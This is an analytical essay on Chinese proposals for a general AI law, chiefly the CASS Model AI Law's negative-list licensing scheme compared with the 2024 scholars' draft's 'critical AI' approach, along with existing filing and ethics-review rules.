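# The negative-list approach in Chinese scholars' draft AI laws

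## Negative lists in Chinese regulation and the plans for an AI law

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2023 a team of legal scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing, has been publishing a proposal called the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, now in its third version. Its central device is a "negative list" (负面清单) of AI activities, which the state would publish. Anyone wanting to carry on a listed activity would first need a licence, while activities off the list would face lighter duties, mainly a filing with the regulator. The model law has no legal force and is not an official draft.

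### The market-access list

Chinese officials were using negative lists for investment and trade well before anyone proposed one for AI. The broadest is the Market Access Negative List, which determines what lines of business companies may enter nationwide. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issues it with the commerce ministry and the market regulator.

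The list bars all companies from some activities, and officials must refuse any application to enter them. Other activities on the list need a licence. For these, the NDRC (国家发展改革委) explains in *《市场准入负面清单（2025年版）》有关情况的说明* that local governments must publish the legal basis, technical standards, procedure and time limit, so that companies know the requirements in advance. Everything else is open to every company on equal terms.

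A negative list is meant to leave everything not on it open to companies. Under a positive list, which names what companies may do, a new kind of business stays closed until an official adds it, whereas under a negative list it is open from the start and the state has to act if it wants control. Officials summarize this as 非禁即入, roughly "enter unless forbidden", and in a published question-and-answer document the NDRC describes it as giving companies the "residual right to decide".

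The default only holds if officials cannot lengthen the list at will. Items therefore need a basis in a law, an administrative regulation, a State Council decision or a local regulation, although provincial governments may add temporary measures. Ministries may not use their own departmental rules to get around this requirement, and no ministry or region may keep a separate access list. However, with approval from the Party leadership and the State Council, a ministry can impose temporary controls when a sudden major risk appears.

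The list has shrunk from 151 items in the first nationwide edition, in 2018, to 117 in 2022 and 106 in 2025, a cut of about 30 per cent. The item count somewhat overstates the reduction, because one item can hold many separate requirements. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of items fell by 9 per cent, but the national requirements under them fell by only about 3.5 per cent, from 486 to 469. Local requirements fell faster, from 36 to 20. The 2025 edition also added approvals for making and selling e-cigarettes, and an operating certificate for all but the smallest civil drones.

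The NDRC acknowledges that, even off the list, companies still face barriers that appear in no published rule, which Chinese officials call glass doors, spring doors and revolving doors. The authorities have publicised 115 cases of breaches, and the commission concedes that the principle of "enter unless forbidden" is not yet fully established. It also argues that new industries change quickly and unpredictably, so traditional administrative approval suits them badly and they need more flexible arrangements. Supporters of an AI negative list can cite this as a reason to keep the list short, while sceptics can question whether advance licensing suits AI at all.

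The model law shares the market-access list's default but not its whole structure. Its list would contain activities that need a licence. Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, pointed out that version 1.0 had no list of prohibited applications. His comment appeared in DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert responses from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

### Licences and filings

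A licence (许可) is permission that a regulator must grant, and can refuse, before an activity can legally begin. A filing (备案) gives a regulator information for the record and in principle does not need its approval. The market-access list leaves out filing requirements, so a line of business that counts as open may still require a filing. For example, the 2025 revision removed the requirement for engraving official seals because the government had changed it from a licence to a filing.

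In practice, a filing requirement can work like a licence. If officials can refuse the papers or keep sending them back for correction, and the company may not start until they accept, the company is waiting for permission. The official note to the 2025 list forbids authorities from using filing as a disguised licence for activities that require only filing. The rule was presumably written because some authorities had done this.

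### The rules already in force

AI companies in China know filings well. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the drafting of three sets of binding rules on which a general AI law would build. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's guide, gives their dates and scope:

- The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover services that select, rank or push content to users, and they require providers to explain the main workings and to let users switch personalised recommendation off.
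- The deep-synthesis rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, deepfakes included. Providers must verify who their users are and label output that could confuse the public.
- The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and set duties on training data, content and user protection. Research and development that the public cannot use falls outside them.

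All three require a provider to file with the authorities and undergo a security assessment if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could sway public opinion or move people to act together. This test concerns influence over the public, so it is a poor guide to other dangers. A diagnostic system that doctors use inside one hospital would not clearly meet it, even if its errors could badly hurt patients. DLA Piper notes that China has no formal classification of AI by level of risk; the model law's list would provide at least a crude one.

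In a notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, the CAC (国家网信办) reported that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October, 133 of them in the previous two months. Applications that only call a model someone else has already filed register instead with a local office of the regulator, and 955 had done so. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, cite a tally from August 2024 with 188 generative AI entries. If that tally is comparable to the 1,245 figure, the number of filed services has grown more than sixfold in a little over two years.

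These filings are more burdensome than the name suggests. Providers within the regime must complete the filing, and any security assessment that applies, before they launch, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. DLA Piper warns that a provider may have to pass assessments that the authorities themselves conduct. The regulator also enforces the filing requirement, and in April 2026 it opened a nationwide campaign whose targets included services that had not filed. A filing that must be completed before launch, and that can involve an assessment a company may fail, already partly resembles a licence. This is a problem for the model law, because its promise of light treatment for AI off the list depends on filing not becoming a form of licensing.

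The three sets of rules also rank low in the legal order. Wang and colleagues describe four tiers: national laws, administrative regulations, departmental and local rules, and normative documents. The regulator's AI rules are departmental rules. Under the principle behind the market-access list, a ministry should not create an entry licence through such rules alone, so licensing AI would require a higher instrument, most naturally a statute. In an interview with Legal Daily (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at CASS, similarly recommended moving the existing duties of algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment from departmental rules to a higher level of law when the time is right, to give them more authority.

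### The official plan for an AI law

The plan for an AI law dates from May 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, announced in its legislative plan for the year that it would work towards one. The law firm Akin reported in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the State Council intended to submit a draft during 2024 to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws. AI legislation then appeared in the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 notes that no official draft has come out.

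The State Council's 2026 plan, as quoted by Legal Daily, includes accelerating "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee's plan, published on the same day in May, lists AI only as a preparatory item. The bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review as circumstances allow, with no date set.

Officials have repeatedly promised to speed up AI legislation. Justice Minister He Rong did so during the annual session in spring 2026, as did an NDRC spokesperson on 31 July, as TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, told a press conference that China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation alongside narrower laws on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin (财新网) reported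 the remarks in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) and added that the country still had no unified national statute on AI. Three days later, the Standing Committee ratified a treaty establishing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). As of early December 2026, China has neither a general AI law nor a published government draft.

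Zhi defended the delay in Legal Daily, saying that China's path is to regulate separate fields first and write a unified law once conditions are ripe. Industries use AI so differently, Zhi argued, that a law covering them all may contain only vague principles, and legislators should first understand how the technology develops, how industry applies it and how the present rules work. Meanwhile, narrower rules have taken effect. Duties to label AI-generated content began in September 2025, a general clause on AI entered the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026, and rules on AI companions followed in July. Each addition leaves slightly less for a general law to cover, though none creates the general licensing scheme that the model law proposes. Zhi and Zhou Hui both work at CASS, so it would be a mistake to read the model law as the academy's settled view.

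### The drafters and their texts

Zhou Hui is deputy director of the academy's Cyber and Information Law Research Office and chairs a research project on AI ethics and regulation. Zhou's team released version 1.0 of the model law in August 2023, version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and version 3.0 in March 2025. Akin notes that several legal institutes and universities had joined in publishing it by the second version.

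A separate group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft AI law, the scholars' draft, in March 2024, weeks before version 2.0 of the model law. The two are easy to confuse, but only the model law uses a negative list. The scholars' draft puts extra duties on a class of "critical AI" and leaves licensing to other laws. Wang and colleagues call the model law centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered.

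Institutes at Zhejiang University have since added another proposal, released on 24 September 2026. It has 99 articles, cut down from 174 in the first version. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads one of the institutes, explained the main idea to Red Star News (红星新闻) in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Regulators would grade a system's power to act, its cognitive reliability and the impact of its task, and would look for mismatches among these grades. An example is an agent that can run unattended on a task affecting physical safety but cannot recognise abnormal inputs. Scholars who spoke to Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) saw the proposal as a response to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. If companies already object to the number of pre-launch steps, it would be hard to persuade them to accept a new licence as well. Version 2.0 followed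 on 7 November, with more detailed rules on AI agents, according to Yang (杨) in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (2026).

Scholars' drafts are a recognised but unreliable influence on Chinese law-making. When the government announces plans for a law, one or more groups of academics may write a proposal. According to DigiChina, some proposals feed directly into the legislative work and visibly influence the official draft that the legislature publishes for comment, while others come to nothing. The standard example is the law on personal information. A government office asked a team that included Zhou Hanhua, another CASS scholar, to work on the subject, and the team produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the old draft was no longer suitable, and little of it is visible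 in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021.

The 2005 draft was written at the government's request, but it still became outdated. Zhou Hui's team offered version 1.0 more modestly, as a reference for legislative work, and said from the outset that a version 2.0 would follow. Revision is the obvious way to keep a draft current, and the team has produced three versions in under two years. Even so, the latest predates the labelling duties, the new clause in the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on AI companions.

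## How the model law sorts AI into licensed, filed and exempt

The split between licensing and filing comes from Article 23 of version 1.0. Version 2.0 added a third group, AI that needs neither a licence nor a filing. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives all 73 articles of version 1.0 in English and Chinese.

### What goes on the list

A new regulator, the National AI Office, would lead the writing of the list and update it periodically. Under Article 23, it would consider how important the AI is to economic and social development. It would also consider how much harm national security, the public interest, economic order, and the rights of individuals and organisations would suffer if someone attacked, altered or destroyed the AI, or obtained or used it illegally. Commentators noticed at once that the draft includes no entries for the list.

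These criteria give the office wide discretion. Each item on the market-access list needs its own legal basis, whereas the model law would be the basis for the whole AI list, and the office would choose the entries. The harm criterion concerns attacks and illegal use, so it plainly covers software that controls a power grid. It applies less clearly to a system that often makes mistakes even though nobody has tampered with it.

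Article 73 requires the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. It must also publish later revisions promptly, but no minimum notice period applies to them. Version 1.0 also has no grace period for products already on sale when the regulator adds them to the list. On a strict reading, the providers of those products would need a licence from the day the revision applied.

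Article 59 also uses "negative list" to mean a blacklist of foreign offenders. If a foreign organisation or person uses AI to harm China's national security or public interest, or the rights of its citizens, the regulator may put them on this list and restrict or ban their AI activities in China. They may then have no way to operate there, whereas a product on the Article 23 list can go ahead with a licence. An official draft would need a different name for one of the lists to avoid confusion.

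### Getting and keeping a licence

Article 24 requires a licence before research and development as well as before release. The research and development requirement is the most demanding part of the scheme because it covers work that may never be released. Version 1.0 has no general exemption for academic research, but it provides for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the regulator could relax some obligations.

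Under Article 25, an applicant for a licence must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs dedicated staff with expertise in quality, safety, human oversight and compliance, and working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review. It must also have technical safeguards that keep the AI controllable, an emergency plan suited to the risks, and adequate premises, facilities and money.

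An individual researcher could not meet these conditions, and a foreign company would have to work through a Chinese entity led by a Chinese citizen. For AI that is not on the list, Article 41 requires foreign companies only to set up an office or name a representative in China. Listing a type of AI would therefore also restrict foreign access to that part of the market.

The application must include a safety assessment report, a catalogue of technical documents and a summary of logs from the technical safeguards. A company with a finished product could supply these, but Article 26 also requires them from a company seeking permission to begin research, which would struggle because it has no system yet to assess or log.

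Once the regulator accepts an application, it has 10 working days for a preliminary review of the papers and 45 days to decide. Its head may extend the 45 days by 10. In the Chinese text, both periods run from acceptance, so the preliminary review falls inside the 45 days and the longest possible wait after acceptance is 55 days. If the regulator refuses, it must give written reasons. Delay is most likely at two points, because Article 27 sets no deadline for accepting an application and leaves unclear whether the time limits pause while an applicant corrects its papers.

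A separate security review applies to any AI activity that affects or may affect national security, whether or not the product is on the list. The review's result is final.

Each licence states its duration and scope. A company must apply again if it goes beyond that scope, or if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks. Read literally, the wording covers any change in risk, so even an update that made a system safer would require a new application. For software that developers revise every few weeks, how often a company had to reapply would depend on how large a change the regulator was willing to ignore. Renewal is simpler, and a company may apply for it six months before the licence expires.

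Licence holders must also display the licence number on the product, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Providers must make sure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the AI is operating autonomously.

The regulator may suspend a licence and set a deadline for correction if the holder breaks the law and has a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It may revoke the licence if the holder misses the deadline or has another incident or penalty after the suspension.

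### What applies off the list

A provider whose product is not on the negative list must file within 10 working days after launch. It submits its contact details, the product's name, form and field of use, the types of algorithm involved, a safety self-assessment and the information the regulator will make public. If the papers are complete, the authority must record them within 30 working days and issue a filing number. If they are incomplete, it has 10 working days to ask for the rest. Article 45 does not let the authority reject complete papers because it objects to the product.

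This filing is much lighter than the current one for generative AI services, but it is less clear how much companies would gain from it. Version 1.0 does not repeal the existing rules, and Article 39 requires developers and providers to carry out safety assessments under "relevant national regulations". The provider of a chatbot that can sway public opinion might still have to complete the current assessment and filing first, then file again after launch.

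Most of the other duties in version 1.0 apply both on and off the list:

- Developers and providers must carry out security testing before launch, fix defects, guard against harmful bias and undergo whatever ethics review national rules require.
- Providers must manage risks throughout the product's life and keep the records for at least three years. If a security incident occurs, they must report it to the authorities and usually tell users.
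- Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. If a product strongly affects individuals' rights and interests, its users can demand an explanation of how it reaches decisions.
- Providers must audit their data, models and outputs at least once every two years. Before closing a service, they must give 30 working days' notice.

Unlisted AI would not need prior approval, but most other requirements would still apply. A small company might find the audit and record-keeping more burdensome than the filing.

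### Foundation models

Developers of foundation models have further duties under Article 43, whether or not the negative list applies to them. They must manage security risks, data and their models. They must write rules for companies that build on those models, help the companies comply, and cut off any that seriously break the law. They must also publish a social responsibility report every year and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

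Qiheng Chen, writing in DigiChina's forum on the draft, described foundation-model companies as gatekeepers under this scheme because they would police downstream companies. Chen also objected that version 1.0 had no separate rules for open-source models, whose developers may lack the resources for ongoing compliance. The objection is strong because Article 43 has no size threshold and the draft never defines a foundation model, so a university group that released a small model could need an external supervisory body.

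The Chinese text of Article 71 defines a developer as someone who engages *only* in research and development. Read literally, this definition would make a company that trains a foundation model and also sells access to it a provider rather than a developer, so Article 43 would not apply to it. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since the largest AI companies do both.

### Fines

Under Article 63, a company that develops or provides listed AI without a licence, or goes beyond its licence, must stop and faces a fine of up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue. Article 63 cites Article 32 as the provision breached, but Article 32 only lets people ask the regulator for clarification about listed AI. The ban on unlicensed activity is in Article 24. The article numbers probably shifted during drafting. The Chinese text of Article 64 also wrongly cites Article 42 for a cancellation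 procedure that is in Article 49.

Article 61 sets the penalties for breaching Articles 34 to 51, including for failure to file. The regulator first orders the company to correct the problem, issues a warning and confiscates illegal gains, and may halt the service. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of the previous year's revenue, and responsible managers face personal fines of up to 1 million yuan. Article 61 does not cover Article 33, so there is no fine for failing to test a product before launch.

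Under the two fining rules, a company with revenue below 1.25 billion yuan could in principle face a larger fine for a serious failure to file than for operating without a licence, because 4 per cent of its revenue is less than 50 million yuan. A start-up with no revenue in the previous year could not be fined under Article 63 at all, because the fine is a percentage of that revenue. The regulator might get round this by also penalising an unlicensed provider under Article 61 for breaching the extra duties on listed AI.

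These figures are upper limits. Under Article 62, the regulator is to consider intent, damage and any remedial steps. Article 69 exempts a company from administrative punishment if its compliance programme passes an evaluation.

### Changes in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 kept the licence requirement but narrowed the filing duty, as Zhou Hui explained in the journal symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024). Research, development and provision on the negative list still need a licence in advance. For activities not on the list, only providers with more than a certain number of users must file. Smaller services and pure research and development are exempt, which Zhou presented as a way to reduce compliance costs.

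The exemption for small services is the real change, because unlisted research was probably already exempt under Article 44 of version 1.0, which placed the filing duty on providers alone. Zhou gives no figure for the user threshold, and without one nobody can estimate how many companies would benefit. The exemption covers only filing. In Zhou's account, developers and providers still have general duties on fairness, explanation, ethics review and safety, and those on the list have further duties.

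MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that the drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 Chinese academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. The new version partly addressed Chen's complaint about open source. According to Zhou, providers of free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. The draft also proposed tax credits for spending on AI safety, and special zones where cities would have more freedom to set their own AI rules.

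Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025. The abstract of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, still describes licensing and registration based on a negative list. Most of the additions it mentions concern other matters, including a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users and more support for small companies. Legal Daily likewise emphasised both ethics governance throughout a technology's life and a mechanism for reviewing and adjusting policy.

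That mechanism could affect the list indirectly. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a requirement to check whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology and its risks. If the negative list counts as such an instrument, the regulator could regularly remove entries as well as add them. The abstract does not mention the user threshold, so it is safest to attribute the exemption for small services to version 2.0.

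### A diagnostic tool on and off the list

Suppose version 1.0 were in force and a Chinese company with annual revenue of 300 million yuan wanted to build a system that looks for lung cancer in chest scans and sell it to hospitals for radiologists to use. The company would have to deal with the health regulators whether or not the product was on the negative list. Legal 500 notes that these regulators already oversee medical AI.

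The dates below are based on three assumptions. Development takes a little over 13 months, a listed product needs separate licences for research and release, and the regulator grants both but takes its full 55 days each time. Working days are Monday to Friday, ignoring public holidays.

| Step | On the list | Off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator accepts research application | 2 March 2027 | Not needed |
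| Research begins | 27 April 2027 | 2 March 2027 |
| Product is ready | 6 June 2028 | 11 April 2028 |
| Regulator accepts release application | 6 June 2028 | Not needed |
| Launch | 1 August 2028 | 11 April 2028 |
| Filing deadline | Not needed | 25 April 2028 |
| First audit due, counting from launch | August 2030 | April 2030 |

Listing delays the launch by 16 weeks. This is tolerable for a medical product, and the company would probably worry more about a refusal, or about the cost of the staff and systems it must have in place before research begins.

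The requirements also differ after launch. Suppose the company adapts the system for children's scans. If the system is on the list, the company would have to apply again, because both the use and the patients have changed in ways that affect the risks, and it might wait another 55 days. If the system is not on the list, the company would update its risk assessment and amend the filing within 10 working days if any filed information had changed.

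A company that launched a product on the negative list without a licence could be fined up to 12 million yuan under Article 63, assuming the reference to Article 32 is corrected. If the product was not on the list and the company failed to file, it would first be ordered to do so. If it refused, it could be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 50 million if the regulator considered the case serious.

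Under version 2.0, an unlisted diagnostic tool might not need a filing. Version 1.0 defines users as those who put an AI system to its intended use, which here suggests the hospitals or their radiologists rather than the patients. If version 2.0 counts users the same way, a tool that reads a million patients' scans could have only a thousand users. A popular photo filter would then be more likely to reach the user threshold for filing than a system that helps decide who receives cancer treatment. The regulator would have to put the diagnostic tool on the list to be sure of hearing about it before something went wrong.

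## Why the drafters chose a list, and what the 2024 scholars' draft does instead

A common alternative to a negative list is to sort all AI into several grades of risk and impose heavier duties on the higher grades. Zhou Hui's team was wary of grading, and Zhou explained why in the Beihang University symposium of May 2024. In the same issue, Zhang Linghan defended the scholars' draft, which does grade AI.

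### The argument for a list

Zhou wrote that because AI changes quickly and could still grow a great deal, the law should avoid unclear standards for grading its risks, which would unsettle companies' business plans and raise their compliance costs. Zhou expected a list to confine prior approval to the key risks and so leave room for innovation. Johanna Costigan reported in DigiChina's forum that Wang Jun, another drafter, thought consumers' distrust was limiting the industry's growth and that clear obligations would improve the business environment.

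The pace of change is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, because a legislature cannot amend one every few months. It is a weaker reason to prefer a list, since a regulator can revise a grading guide just as easily. Rapid change also creates a problem for lists, because a new kind of AI is not on the list when it first appears. Under the model law, a company could launch a dangerous new system without a licence until the regulator noticed the danger and added an entry, whereas a standard based on harm would cover the system from the day it appeared.

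Zhou's point about clarity is stronger. A company can check a published list to see whether it needs a licence, whereas under a risk scale it must judge how dangerous its own product is. But a negative list is in effect a scale with two grades, and the regulator still has to decide where to draw the line between them. Article 23 of version 1.0 bases the list on almost the same factors, importance and potential harm, as Article 61 of the scholars' draft uses for its grades.

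The list saves work because the regulator judges a whole class of AI once, so each company doesn't have to do it again. How much work it saves depends on the wording. An entry for software that controls city water supplies would leave little doubt about what it covers. An entry for AI with a major effect on health would force every medical software company to assess its own risk again, which is the problem Zhou wanted to avoid.

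The claim that a list confines prior approval to the key risks has the least support, because version 1.0 sets no limit on the number or breadth of entries. A regulator also has a reason to list too much, because it may get the blame if it leaves something off and an accident follows, but nobody blames it for products that companies never built.

### Objections to a list without entries

When version 1.0 came out, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which led the draft's English translation, wrote in DigiChina's forum that the balance between innovation and safety would depend on exactly what regulators put on the list. The draft did not explain how the list would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the forum, warned that a long, broad or vague list could still hold back technology, and objected that the draft gave no details or criteria on this point.

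Shi slightly overstates the gap, since Article 23 does contain criteria. But they are so general that one regulator applying them in good faith could list five types of AI and another could list fifty.

In the symposium, Zhou Hui argued that when it is too early to settle a question, the law should set a direction and leave room for later rules. That is a fair reason to keep the entries out of the statute, but it does not explain why the draft came without even an illustrative list, which would have shown companies what the drafters had in mind without binding anyone.

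Version 1.0 offers some safeguards: advance publication, periodic updates and a right to ask for clarification. Six months' notice of the first list would give companies time to prepare, and perhaps to lobby against entries they thought too broad. Updates could help or hurt companies, since the regulator can add entries as well as remove them. The right to ask for clarification would help a company facing a vague entry, provided the regulator answered quickly and stood by its answer.

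These safeguards deal with surprise and confusion, but they would do little about a list that was clear and well publicised but far too long. The market-access list is better protected because each entry needs a basis in a higher-ranking rule. A similar requirement for AI would meet Shi's objection more directly, as would a rule that entries lapse after a few years unless the regulator gives reasons for renewing them.

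### Lists in existing Chinese rules

Chinese authorities have already written lists for AI, which suggest what entries might look like. Neither example below enacts the model law.

Shanghai adopted a regulation on its AI industry in September 2022, almost a year before version 1.0. Article 65 puts high-risk AI products and services under "list management" and requires a compliance review based on necessity, legitimacy and controllability, according to the official English text, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2024). For low- and medium-risk AI, companies disclose information beforehand and the authorities step in afterwards if necessary. Zhou later proposed a very similar division for the whole country.

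Article 9 of the Chinese text uses the term "negative list" and directs the city's economy and information department to explore one for AI research, applications and other areas. The preceding sentence encourages all innovation that the rules do not expressly prohibit, so the city's legislators may have had a list of bans in mind.

However, the regulation names no high-risk products and leaves the review procedure to the city government. Shanghai's legislators, like the model law's drafters, found it easier to agree on having a list than on what to put in it. Wang and colleagues are dismissive of local AI rules in general, which they say mostly repeat existing provisions and promote local industry.

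The national ethics rules of April 2026 do contain entries. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued them, and Han Kun (2026), a law firm, gives 2 April as the date they took effect. The rules require institutions to review the ethics of AI research and development that could threaten such things as human dignity, public order or health. For three types of project, outside experts must check the result. The industry ministry lists them in its official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026):

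- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

An institution's own ethics committee, or a service centre it hires, first reviews a listed project. The institution then applies to the provincial or national authorities, who assemble a group of experts. The committee or centre makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion, and normally checks the project again at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for unlisted work. Under the rules, as translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, the committee and the experts have 30 days each. A listed project could therefore wait about 60 days, close to the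 model law's 55-day maximum for a licence.

Geopolitechs calls the procedure "quasi-administrative approval". It differs from the model law's licence because the committee or service centre formally makes the final decision, and no national AI office exists to issue a permit. But under this procedure China already checks some AI research in advance, so the model law's requirement of a licence before research is less of a departure than it first appears.

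The entries are also vague, because they depend on words such as "strongly" and "highly", which a company must interpret for itself. The lung-cancer tool from the earlier example is probably not "highly autonomous" if radiologists check every scan, but it might be if a hospital lets it clear healthy patients unaided. The developer may not know in advance how hospitals will use it. In May 2026 gov.cn, the central government's website, reported on a pilot programme that aims to turn experience from reviews into technical standards, which could make the boundaries clearer.

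Vague entries have the advantage of lasting. The general ethics rules of 2023 listed the same three types, and the ministries kept them in 2026 despite the changes in AI since then. A list of specific products would have been clearer but would have needed constant revision. These entries suggest that it is hard to make a list both predictable for companies and suited to fast-moving technology, as Zhou wanted.

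The ethics rules handle overlap better than version 1.0 does. Article 26 lets a project skip the expert check if it already falls under registration, filing or approval rules that cover ethics, including those on generative AI. Many chatbots that can influence public opinion may qualify. A national negative list would need a similar provision, or a single project could need a licence, an expert ethics check and a filing.

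### Critical AI in the scholars' draft

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, gave the scholars' draft the title of an enacted law, but it is a proposal by seven academics and researchers. Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation does. The main extra duties fall on critical AI, which Article 50 defines as:

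- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- other cases set out in laws or administrative regulations.

The draft gives no figures for the foundation-model threshold, leaving a gap much like the one in the model law's list. The authorities would identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider would have seven working days from receiving the notice to register on a national platform, and the regulator would have 30 working days to record the registration or ask for more material.

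Developers and providers of critical AI must assess its security risks at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the regulator. They also need a dedicated security team, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. All other AI within the law's scope still needs a risk assessment before launch, which a company may carry out itself.

The draft also changes who has to prove what in court. When ordinary AI causes damage, the provider is liable if it failed to meet its obligations under the law. When critical AI causes damage, the provider is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. This matters because an injured person rarely has access to the training data, test results or logs that would show what went wrong. But the draft does not make clear whether a court could treat a product as critical before the regulator had identified it. If so, a provider might learn only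 during a lawsuit that it had the burden of proof.

The draft exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI entirely. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, explained in the symposium that if the law covered pure research, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, and that developers of open-source models can hardly control what others do with them. Han would still regulate development work that leads to a product for other people.

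The open-source exemption is very broad. A foundation model could count as critical AI if its developer sold access to it, but fall outside the law if the developer released it free as open source. The draft does not define open source, so a dispute over a model's licence terms could decide whether any of the duties apply. Zhou Hui's *Legal Governance of Open-Source Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is more cautious. It supports the development of open-source models but recommends drawing up a negative list as part of the rules for them.

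### Why the scholars' draft has no general licence

Zhang Linghan starts from nearly the same premise as Zhou Hui. In the symposium, Zhang argued that the AI industry's future is highly uncertain, so the law needs regulation that can evolve. Zhang said regulators should adjust the grades as technology, industries and uses change. This would avoid treating all AI alike and spare ordinary developers the duties needed for critical AI. Zhang also quoted Premier Li Qiang's remark that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity, and wanted the law to leave companies some room for error.

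Six of the symposium's eight contributors had helped to write the scholars' draft, and their essays partly explain why it has no general licence, though none of the eight criticised Zhou's licence by name. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a telecommunications research academy, argued that China is still catching up in AI and that strict rules for everyone would slow it further. Cheng wanted the law to concentrate on defined areas, with separate legislation for each industry covering matters such as road access for self-driving cars. Zheng Zhifeng similarly recommended clauses that leave market access to other laws.

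The scholars' draft therefore still requires licences for some uses of AI, but under industry rules. Self-driving cars need them for road tests and commercial use, and anyone using AI to provide medical services needs the usual qualifications. Wang and colleagues contrast the draft with a system requiring "pre-approval for all AI technologies", but the model law doesn't require that either, because its licence covers only listed activities. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI should be licensed by a new national office with a single list or by each industry's existing authorities. A single office could deal with dangers that cross industries, such as those from foundation models, but a health regulator is more likely to know whether a diagnostic tool is safe.

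The case for licensing in advance is strongest where harm would be severe and hard to reverse. Under the scholars' draft, a company could be ordered to correct a faulty system or pay compensation, but by then the damage might already have happened. Outside the industries that have their own licences, the draft gives regulators no general power to hold back a critical system until they are satisfied with it.

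### How the two drafts compare

| | Model law | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI with extra duties | AI on a list the regulator publishes | AI that the regulator identifies as critical |
| Permission before research | Licence for listed AI | None, unless another law requires it |
| Permission before launch | Licence for listed AI | None, unless another law requires it |
| Free, open-source AI | Covered, with possible relief from liability in version 2.0 | Exempt |
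| Highest company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue (version 1.0) | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |

A precise negative list would be more predictable than the scholars' draft for a company deciding whether to start a project. The company could check the list before spending any money, whereas under the scholars' draft it might have to wait for a notice to be sure that its AI was critical. But an unexpected change in its product's status would be less disruptive under the scholars' draft. The company would have to register and take on more duties, but it could keep selling. If the model law's regulator added the product to the list, the company might have to stop selling it until it obtained a licence.

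The scholars' draft is also more flexible, since regulators can adjust its grades by industry and use without closing the market to anyone. But they may act late, because many AI products would not have to register under the draft unless another law required it. Regulators would therefore depend on inspections, complaints and other filing systems to find critical AI. They could have similar trouble under the model law with products that are not on its list, especially those with few users.

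Both drafts give regulators a lot of discretion, but over different decisions. The model law's regulator would choose the entries on the list and then decide each application. Under the scholars' draft, the statute would fix the main types of critical AI, and only a law or administrative regulation could add another. Regulators would still decide which systems meet the definitions. A negative list at least applies to every company doing the same thing, while case-by-case identification could burden one company and miss its competitor.

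The lung-cancer tool would probably count as critical AI, because a patient could die if it missed a tumour. Its developer could begin research and launch the tool without a separate AI licence, subject to the health regulators' rules. Once the authorities identified the tool as critical, the developer would have to register and assess it every year. If a patient sued over a missed tumour, the developer would have to prove that it was not at fault. If the tool were on the model law's list, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before scanning any patients.

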